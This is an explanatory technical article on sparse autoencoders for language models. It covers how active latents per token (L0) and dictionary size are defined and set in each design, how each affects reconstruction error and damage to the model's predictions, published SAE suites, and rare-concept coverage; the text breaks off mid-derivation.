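# Active latents per token (L0) and dictionary size in sparse autoencoders for language models

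## What a sparse autoencoder is, and what L0 and dictionary size measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It has two layers. The first converts a vector from inside the language model into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. The second multiplies each non-zero number by a learned direction and adds the results to approximate the original vector. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

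L0 is the number of directions an SAE uses on a given token, and dictionary size is the total number it has. Published SAEs mostly have L0s between about 10 and 300, and dictionary sizes between about 16,000 and 34 million. An SAE's description of a token looks simple because L0 is small and thorough because the dictionary is large, but researchers disagree about whether it can be both.

### Activations and superposition

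A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every token, each layer produces an activation vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Each model has a fixed $d$, such as 768 for GPT-2 small, 4,096 for Qwen3-8B and 5,120 for Qwen3.5-27B. Most SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

Reading such a vector one coordinate at a time works badly, because a single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (a property of the input, such as "is written in French") has its own direction in the $d$-dimensional space, and the activation is roughly the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features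 than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal and are only nearly so. Overlap alone is a weak condition, since any set of more than $d$ directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition to the definition of superposition, which is that a single decoder must be able to recover each feature to within a stated error.

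How much overlap does the geometry impose? For $N$ directions of unit length in $d$ dimensions, a classical result called the Welch bound says that at least one pair must have a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}}$$

or more, in absolute value. With 34 million directions in 4,096 dimensions this comes to about 0.016, an angle of roughly 89 degrees. That is a floor, and real arrangements can be well above it, but the floor itself is low.

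Small overlaps still add up if many features are present together, so superposition also needs sparsity. In the smallest example Shi and colleagues work through, two features share one dimension. One points up, the other points down, and each is present independently with probability $p$. One ReLU (a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero) recovers the first feature from the positive side, and a second recovers the other from the negative side. Errors occur only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$, so the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always guessing "absent" for the other has an expected squared error of $p$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing makes the error fifty times smaller.

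Three features can share a plane in the same way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A decoder can recover any one of them exactly if the other two are absent. If all three are present at equal strength, their sum is the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish this case from all three being absent.

Superposition works only if few features are present at once, which is why we expect a low L0. Superposition remains a hypothesis about trained language models. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE will return a reconstruction even when the model's features violate the method's assumptions, so a decent reconstruction is weak evidence that those assumptions hold.

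### The two layers and the loss

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic design, for an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and a dictionary of $n$ latents, as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has $n$ rows of length $d$, and the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has $n$ columns of length $d$. The vectors $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Row $i$ of the encoder and column $i$ of the decoder make up latent $i$. The row determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and the column is the direction the latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when $z_i$ is nonzero.

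This report calls the units an SAE learns "latents", following *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which reserves "feature" for the properties that the language model is supposed to represent. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that the latents match those properties, something SAEs are supposed to establish.

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, averaged over many tokens, under some pressure to keep $z$ sparse. Without that pressure, the network could copy its input, because there are far more latents than dimensions, and we would learn nothing from the latents.

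### How each design sets L0

SAE designs differ mainly in how they apply that pressure, and the differences matter for what a quoted L0 means.

The oldest of the common designs adds an L1 penalty, a charge proportional to the sum of the activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\lVert w_i\rVert_2\Big],$$

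where $w_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$. The factor $\lVert w_i\rVert_2$ closes a loophole: without it, training could shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen every $w_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction exactly as it was. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ (Templeton and colleagues used 5, a value that means something only relative to how they scaled the activations), trains the SAE, and then counts how many latents fire. L0 is an outcome here, and hitting a particular value takes trial and error.

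The L1 penalty also makes activations too small, because it penalizes their size as well as their presence. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing which latents were active on each token and solving again for the best magnitudes. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the magnitudes rose on average.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$, sets inputs below it to zero, and passes inputs above it through unchanged. The penalty can then apply directly to the number of non-zero entries of $z$, as $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$. A small change in a threshold almost never changes this number, so the slope used by gradient descent is zero. Lieberum and colleagues instead use an estimated slope, taken from inputs in a narrow band around the threshold. A band that is too wide biases the estimate and worsens reconstruction, while one that is too narrow keeps the thresholds from training,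 so the SAE does not become sparse.

This design still controls L0 indirectly, because $\lambda$ sets the penalty per active latent, not how many latents will improve reconstruction enough to outweigh it. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with a range of $\lambda$ values and released several for each place in the model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) changed the penalty for the successor suite to the squared difference between the number of active latents and a chosen target, which pulls the average towards the target from both above and below.

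TopK drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. The encoder computes all $n$ inputs, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$ on every token, except in the rare case where one of the $k$ largest inputs is negative. Fixing L0 makes SAEs easy to compare, and dropping the penalty removes the shrinkage. However, TopK uses as many latents on a trivial token as on a difficult one, which Gao and colleagues list as probably suboptimal.

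BatchTopK relaxes the rule by choosing over a whole batch of tokens. With 4,096 tokens in the batch and $k = 50$, it keeps the 204,800 largest inputs in the batch. Tokens get 50 latents on average, but one may get 20 and another 90. The drawback is that whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) also allows a variable count, but it trains with TopK and afterwards replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold, set so that $k$ latents fire on average over the training text. After the change, whether a latent fires doesn't depend on how strongly the others respond.

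An L0 of 50 can therefore mean that 50 latents are active on every token, or that the number varies widely between tokens and averages 50. L0 also depends on the text used to measure it. *Gemma Scope* labels each SAE with its L0, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) remeasured two of them on a set of Wikipedia articles. The SAEs labelled 36 and 70 had L0s of 38.3 and 76.1 on those articles. The differences are small, but an L0 quoted to three digits is specific to both the SAE and the text.

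### Counting by token and counting by latent

With the designs in hand, the definitions are short.

L0 is the number of latents with a non-zero activation on a token. Papers usually report the average over many tokens, $\mathbb{E}_x \lVert z(x)\rVert_0$. (The name comes from the notation for vector norms, though a count of non-zero entries is not really a norm.)

Dictionary size, $n$, is the total number of latents. Many papers call it width, or report the ratio $n/d$, called the "expansion factor". Researchers set dictionary size before training. Each extra latent adds a row and a column of $d$ weights, whereas raising $k$ adds no weights. An SAE with 131,072 latents on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where $d$ is 4,096, has more than a billion weights, compared with eight billion in the whole model.

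The firing frequency $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. A latent is dead if it never fires in a long test sample. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues followed them. Whether a latent counts as dead therefore depends on the sample, and one that fires once in a hundred million tokens would usually count as dead in a sample of this size.

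These quantities are tied together. Take $T$ tokens and imagine a grid with a row for each latent and a column for each token, with a 1 wherever the latent fires. The total number of 1s is the same whether one adds up the columns or the rows. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\mathrm{L0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[z_i(x_t) > 0] = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[z_i(x_t) > 0] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

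Average L0 is the sum of all the firing frequencies. Here is the grid for an invented dictionary of five latents and a sentence of ten tokens:

| Latent | The | old | bridge | in | Paris | closed | on | 3 | May | . | $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Places and structures | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
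| Dates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Second half of a sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chess notation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Active on the token** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **1.3** |

The bottom row adds up to 13, which is an average of 1.3 per token over the ten tokens. The last column also adds up to 1.3. The chess latent increases $n$ by one but doesn't change L0.

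Average L0 equals the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. This holds exactly on any sample and for every design, without assumptions about independence or language. Because a latent's firing frequency is its contribution to average L0 over a batch, McDougall and colleagues can reuse the methods used to penalize L0 to discourage latents from firing too often.

Dividing both sides by $n$ gives something more useful for thinking about large dictionaries. The average firing frequency of a latent is $\mathrm{L0}/n$, which is also the share of the dictionary active on an average token. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has 33,554,432 latents and an L0 below 300, so fewer than 9 latents in a million are active at a time, which is below 1 in 100,000. (Roughly 65% of those latents were dead. Counting only the 12 million or so that were alive, the ceiling is about 1 in 40,000.)

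If L0 stays fixed while the dictionary grows, latents fire less often on average. In a TopK SAE, the latents' firing frequencies add up to $k$ regardless of dictionary size. We can't tell from this arithmetic alone whether the model has rare features for the rare latents to track, which requires evidence from the latents themselves.

Latents also fire at very uneven rates. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of firing frequency has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which implies a long tail of frequent latents and a typical latent that fires much less often than the mean. When they inspected the most active latents in various SAEs for GPT-2 small by hand, they repeatedly found the same ones. One fires more strongly the later a token comes in the context and is active on about 40% of tokens. Another fires more strongly the earlier a token comes and is active on about 35%. A latent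 for the first position in the text is active on about 30%, mostly at low values that look like interference, and a latent for repetitive text is active on about 20%. Together, these four contribute about 1.25 to L0. In an SAE with $k = 32$, that is about 4% of the active latents, on every kind of text, and they encode information that has little to do with the text's subject.

### Published SAEs

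The table gives L0 and dictionary size for some of the best-known SAEs. The first five rows, all from 2024, list SAEs and language models that are now outdated.

| Year | Source | Language model | Design | Dictionary size $n$ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | ReLU with L1 penalty | 1M, 4M, 34M | under 300 |
| 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | TopK | up to 16M | exactly $k$ |
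| 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | TopK | 131K | 32 |
| 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | JumpReLU | 16K to 1M | several per site, such as 36 and 70 |
| 2024 | He and colleagues, *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK, then a threshold | 32K, 128K | about 50 |
| 2025 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | JumpReLU with a target | 16K to 1M | 10 to 150 |
| 2026 | *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (seven models) | TopK | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |
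| 2026 | He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | JumpReLU with a target | 16K, 65K | 80 or 160 |

The two newest rows both come from Alibaba. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is by the company's Qwen team, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate suite for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, also listed SAEs that are not in the table, for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

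L0 has hardly changed over time and varies within a factor of thirty across the table, while dictionary size varies by a factor of two thousand. The share of the dictionary active on a token therefore ranges from about 1 in 100, for the Qwen3-1.7B SAE with 16K latents and an L0 of 160, to 1 in 100,000 for the largest Claude dictionary.

Dictionaries have not kept growing along with the models, and none in the lower half of the table exceeds about a million latents. This is probably partly because the open suites mostly offer an SAE for every layer, and often for several places within each, whereas the two very large dictionaries from 2024 each describe a single layer. The main *Gemma Scope* release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, about as many as the one dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and training the suite took over a fifth of the computing power used to train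 GPT-3. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the post that introduced the newer suite, recommends that most people use 262K latents, which is not the largest size available, and an L0 of 30 to 60.

Each entry under $n$ is the width of a dictionary that somebody fitted, not an estimate of how many features a language model has. Lieberum and colleagues say that many of their own 30 million latents probably overlap, and Shi and colleagues make the same point about the dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4.

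## How L0 and dictionary size each reduce reconstruction error

Raising either L0 or the dictionary size lowers reconstruction error, but the two changes have very different drawbacks and seem to remove different parts of the error.

### Error against L0 at a fixed dictionary size

Suppose that the latents active on a token have decoder directions of unit length that are exactly orthogonal. (Real ones are only nearly so.) If each activation $z_i$ is the length of $x$ along direction $i$, then, leaving out the offset, a reconstruction from a set $S$ of latents has the squared error

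$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - \sum_{i \in S} z_i^2 .$$

Each extra latent reduces the squared reconstruction error by the square of its activation. A TopK encoder keeps the largest activations, so the 21st latent reduces the error by no more than the 20th, and the 200th may reduce it by almost nothing. As L0 increases, the error therefore falls steeply at first and then flattens.

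Each point on a published curve is a separate SAE. Training a single SAE and changing $k$ afterwards gives a different curve, because training fits the directions to a particular L0. When Gao and colleagues tried this with TopK, the error kept falling for values slightly above the $k$ used in training, then rose substantially at higher values. Adding a second loss term for the error at $4k$ fixes the problem but slightly raises the error at $k$.

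For recent numbers we can turn to Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, who measured a set of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024. These are the errors of the TopK ones, all on layer 12:

| L0 | 4K latents | 16K latents | 65K latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.758 | 2.350 | 2.123 |
| 80 | 2.067 | 1.664 | 1.416 |
| 320 | 1.301 | 1.020 | 0.879 |

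Each step down the table multiplies L0 by four, and each step to the right multiplies dictionary size by four. In the 16K column, going from 20 active latents to 80 lowers the error by 0.69, and going from 80 to 320 lowers it by another 0.64. The two reductions are about the same size, but the second required 240 extra latents per token instead of 60, so the reduction per added latent fell to about a quarter.

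A larger dictionary also lowers the error at a given L0. Going from 4K to 65K latents cuts the error by 23% at an L0 of 20, and by about 32% at 80 or 320. Extra latents therefore reduce the error by a larger percentage when more of them can be active at once, up to a point. Yin and colleagues also measured SAEs for Pythia-160m, an older model whose activations have only 768 dimensions. At an L0 of 20, the error again falls as the dictionary grows, from 3.11 with 4K latents to 2.63 with 16K and 2.35 with 65K (in different units from those above). At an L0 of 640, the error barely changes, at 0.15, 0.15 and 0.16 for the same three sizes. Only 2.6% of the latents in the largest dictionary, or about 1,700, fired at all during that test. Presumably the rest weren't needed, since 640 directions at a time are enough to rebuild almost any vector in a space of 768 dimensions.

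### Eight dictionaries for GPT-2

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest clean series of dictionary sizes, with eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, each with twice as many latents as the one before.

| Dictionary size $n$ | L0 | MSE | Change in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | −0.50 |
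| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | −0.33 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −0.26 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | −0.17 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −0.13 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −0.12 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | −0.07 |

Increasing the number of latents 128-fold cuts the error by 58%, and each doubling helps less than the last. All eight SAEs had the same sparsity penalty, which let L0 drift, mostly over the first two doublings, so some of the early improvement is due to L0. From 3,072 latents on, L0 hardly changes, and a 32-fold increase in dictionary size cuts the error by 40%. All eight SAEs also trained on the same 300 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs for GPT-2 small grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$. At that rate, the largest of these dictionaries would need about 18 times as many tokens as the smallest. The largest ones are therefore probably undertrained, and with better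 training the gains might shrink more slowly.

A larger dictionary can reduce error even when the number of active latents stays the same, because some of its latents carry information that a smaller SAE misses. Leask and colleagues investigated this by moving latents from one SAE into another. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.7, adding the latent to the smaller SAE tended to lower its error. When they compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it fires, the error is 3.29 for the 768-latent SAE and 2.52 for the 1,536-latent SAE. On other inputs, the errors are 2.70 and 2.23.

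Adding latents that did have a close counterpart increased the error, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. Replacing the old latents with their counterparts lowered the error and, on average, L0. L0 is nearly constant in the table because a larger dictionary uses fewer latents per token to represent what the smaller one already covered, and latents for what the smaller one missed offset that reduction.

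### Sixteen times the latents or four times the L0

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4, in which 1 is the error of always guessing the average activation:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}.$$

For an SAE with about a million latents ($2^{20}$) and $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of 0.356. Using 16 times as many latents would reduce this to 0.299, and quadrupling L0 to $k = 128$ would reduce it to 0.277. Either change lowers the first term from 0.157 to 0.100. Raising $k$ reduces the error further because it also lowers the second term, which doesn't contain $n$, from 0.199 to 0.177. Reaching 0.277 with $k$ still at 32 would take about 72 times as many latents. The formula holds only while $k$ is far below the number of dimensions.

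The Gemma table shows the same pattern. With a baseline of 4K latents and an L0 of 20, making the dictionary sixteen times larger gives an error of 2.123, while making L0 four times higher instead gives 2.067.

Raising L0 also takes far less compute than enlarging the dictionary, since only extra latents add weights. Gao and colleagues estimate that for GPT-4, a dictionary with sixteen times as many latents also needs about six times as much text to finish training, so the total compute grows roughly a hundredfold. Researchers still keep L0 low and enlarge the dictionary instead, because people have to read the result, and 128 active latents on every token are much harder to read than 32.

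How much a larger dictionary helps depends on the layer. The GPT-4 formula describes a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) estimated the benefit for each of the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 of the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released. The benefit was low in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, at close to the GPT-4 value. So the formula may well overestimate how much a larger dictionary helps in middle layers, which many people study. The formula also doesn't carry over unchanged to larger models. Within the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues found that at $k = 32$ larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added.

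### The error that remains

The second term of the formula is the error it predicts would remain at a given $k$ with an infinitely large dictionary. Gao and colleagues call this irreducible loss. The name can't be literally true, since an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild any activation with a single latent, but the error levels off as if towards a floor over the sizes they trained. They suggest that activations may contain something besides sparse directions, such as noise.

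Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this leftover directly. For each of several hundred SAEs they took the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ and fitted the linear map that best predicts it from $x$. If the dictionary simply lacks some features, their directions end up in the error, and a linear map can read most of them off $x$. For a typical SAE, the map predicted about half of the error vector, though this ranged from 15% to 72%. (The map was not merely correcting reconstructions that are too short. In that case its output would point almost exactly along $x$, and the actual cosine was around 0.5.)

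In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the predictable part of the reconstruction error shrank as the dictionary grew. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0 and fell only when L0 rose, though in other layers it also fell somewhat with dictionary size. These results fit the GPT-4 formula well and suggest that a larger dictionary mainly supplies missing features, while a higher L0 also reduces some other source of error.

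Engels and colleagues ruled out one explanation for the unpredictable part of the error, that the encoder picks the wrong latents. They kept the decoder directions and chose the active latents again with a slower search, allowing the same number per token. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, and the unpredictable part barely changed. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on the predictable part. Latents from the first SAE also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both gaps are in the expected direction, but we would expect much larger ones if the predictable part consisted of missing features and the unpredictable part contained none.

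Zaher and colleagues propose that some reconstruction error comes from curvature. Some features may vary continuously along a curved surface, called a feature manifold, instead of being on or off. A few active latents span only a flat region, which can touch the curved surface at a point but diverges from it with the square of the distance from that point. To test this, they made 150 artificial surfaces, varying the number of dimensions and the curvature independently, and trained TopK SAEs on them with $k = 32$ and 256 to 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. Among surfaces with seven or more dimensions, the number of dimensions alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the error remaining at the largest dictionary size.

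There is less evidence from real models. Only six layers, three in each of two Gemma models, have SAEs in enough sizes to estimate an error floor. In both models, the layers with more curvature and more dimensions had higher floors. This ordering would occur in both models by chance about 1 time in 36.

Curved features, or manifolds, could also make a fall in reconstruction error misleading. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model mathematically how an SAE divides its latents among features. Under some conditions in their model, manifolds cause the SAE to learn far fewer features than it has latents. Their evidence on whether real SAEs meet those conditions is preliminary.

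Many papers report the percentage of variance explained, which makes it easy to underestimate the remaining error. In the middle layers of the models that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined, a single direction holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance because a few coordinates have enormous values. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost exactly, which inflates the percentage explained. On Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs with an L0 of 64 explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. The dictionaries in that study were only four times as wide as the activations, so larger ones should do better. Comparisons between SAEs on the same layer, like those in the tables above, are mostly safe because the dominant direction contributes almost nothing to the squared error.

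### Damage to the model's predictions

Some parts of a language model's activations affect its output more than others, so a small squared error can still make its predictions much worse. The usual test is to run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ at one layer, and measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises. This loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct next token.

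For Gemma-2-2B SAEs with an L0 of 20, Yin and colleagues report that reconstruction raises the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.547 nats at 4K latents, 0.344 at 16K and 0.250 at 65K. From 4K to 65K latents, the squared error falls by 23% and the loss increase falls by more than half. With 65K latents and an L0 of 80, the loss increase is 0.094 nats. An increase of 0.250 nats makes the model about as uncertain as if it had 28% more equally likely tokens to choose from, and 0.094 corresponds to about 10% more.

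Many papers instead report "loss recovered", which compares the rise in loss from using the reconstruction with the rise from deleting the activation. On this scale the Gemma SAE with 16K latents and an L0 of 20 scores 96.4%, even though it leaves the model with the equivalent of 41% more tokens to choose from. The score is high because deleting the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction is better. Gao and colleagues got a score of 98.2% when they put their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4. They preferred to compare training compute, and found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction had the loss of a model trained with 10% as much. The 2026 figures from Yin and colleagues are better, but they describe much smaller language models.

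Engels and colleagues found that restoring either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the remaining error reduced the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size. They also recount that in 2024 Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length did. Later work replaced the random changes with steps from one real activation towards another, and the difference disappeared. SAE errors therefore don't look uniquely harmful. They resemble meaningful changes to the activation, while random changes mostly have little effect on the model's output.

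Lieberum and colleagues found that the effect of reconstruction error also depends on where the SAE is applied. SAEs left similar shares of variance unexplained in the residual stream and in the outputs of individual sublayers, but the errors in the residual stream consistently did more damage to the language model's predictions. They attribute this to each sublayer adding only a small fraction of the stream, so that even a large error in one sublayer's output is a small error in what later layers receive.

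Gao and colleagues found that squared error predicts the damage very well within one family of SAEs when L0 is fixed and only the dictionary size changes. It predicts damage less well across different SAE designs. Yin and colleagues compared a TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 and a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 155, both trained on Pythia-160m with 4K latents. The TopK SAE had lower squared error (1.30 against 1.34) but did more damage (0.125 against 0.116). Their method replaces the encoder's fixed activation function with a learned one and then briefly retrains the whole SAE. It lowered the squared error of an older SAE for GPT-2 small by only 3% but lowered the damage by 29%, with the same dictionary size and almost the same L0.

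Squared error is a questionable way to compare dictionaries of different sizes. Gao and colleagues note that which latents are active carries more information in a larger dictionary, so a larger dictionary reaches a lower error more easily, whether or not its latents are good. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that when L0 is too low, training can reduce the error by making the latents worse.

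## Why rare concepts call for millions of latents

A larger dictionary lowers the error partly because it has latents for features that a smaller one misses, and those features tend to be rare. An enormous number of people, places, substances and phrases appear in text, most of them very rarely. A dictionary with a separate latent for each has to be huge, but because these latents seldom fire, millions of them may add little to L0.

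### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues searched their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for latents that represent particular concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept or some part of it. An explanation that mentioned only mid-20th century physicists would not count for Feynman, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify.

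They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). All the concepts had one-word names with few other meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This overcounts a few concepts whose names have other common meanings, such as the element lead. Frequent concepts usually had a latent of their own, and rare ones usually didn't. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, and for a given dictionary size the cut-off was at about the same frequency in every category.

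In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Alive latents | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The cut-off is gradual. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the coverage curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided and were S-shaped. So a concept can lack a latent even if it is somewhat more frequent than the threshold, or have one even if it is somewhat rarer.

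If the same rule holds for larger dictionaries, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. That is a long extrapolation, since it is about 85 times as many alive latents as the largest dictionary had. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, an SAE of that size would have about eight trillion weights. It would also need a lot of training text. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, the text has to grow in proportion to the number of features learned. Gao and colleagues found slower growth, $n^{0.6}$, but they measured how much text training needs to converge, and the rarest features hardly affect the overall error.

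Even the largest of the three dictionaries is clearly incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

An SAE can represent a concept in its reconstruction without a dedicated latent by combining several broader ones. In Templeton and colleagues' example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would together specify New York City. So the test measures when a concept gets its own latent, and an SAE may carry information about the concept well before that.

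The test also can't separate a concept's frequency in Claude's training text from its frequency in the SAEs' training text, because the two texts were very similar. Perhaps the model represents rare concepts less distinctly, or perhaps the SAE just saw too few examples of them. There is some evidence that the SAE's text matters on its own. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on 195,000 clinical questions and answers, and these explained up to 20% more variance than SAEs trained on broad text. Narrowing the text is an alternative to enlarging the dictionary. A drug that comes up once in ten million tokens of web text might come up once in ten thousand tokens of clinical text, and by the one-over-alive rule it would then need a dictionary a thousand times smaller.

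### Dead latents

Very large dictionaries have fewer alive latents than their size suggests, as the dead shares in the table show. Going from 4 million to 34 million latents made the dictionary eight times larger, but the number of alive latents grew only a little over fourfold. The dead latents used memory and computation but contributed nothing.

A latent usually dies because, when it doesn't fire, it has no effect on the reconstruction. The reconstruction error then provides no gradient to update it, and it may never fire again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no measures to prevent this, which made the error substantially worse. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the share of dead latents in their own autoencoders.

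Some of the latents counted as dead may only have been rare. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of never firing in the 10-million-token sample. At once in a billion tokens, the chance is 99%, so counting a billion alive latents this way would take a far longer sample. Latents often fire on more than the concept's name, though. The one for Rwanda also fires on descriptions of the country, which makes it more likely to fire in the sample.

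### One latent per feature, in order of frequency

Why would the threshold be so close to one over the number of alive latents? Michaud and colleagues give a simple model of how an SAE divides its latents among features. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that the features' directions are orthogonal. The loss on a token is then the sum of the losses on the features present, and the average loss is

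$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents the SAE spends on it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss each time it occurs.

In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present with strength 1. Each occurrence of a feature with no latent adds 1 to the squared error. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs the feature exactly, and the loss is only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which is less than 1. A second latent brings no benefit. The first latent for feature $i$, which has frequency $p_i$, therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most frequent features.

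The remaining error comes from the features beyond the $N$th. Suppose frequencies follow a power law, $p_i = C\,i^{-(1+a)}$ with $a > 0$. Then

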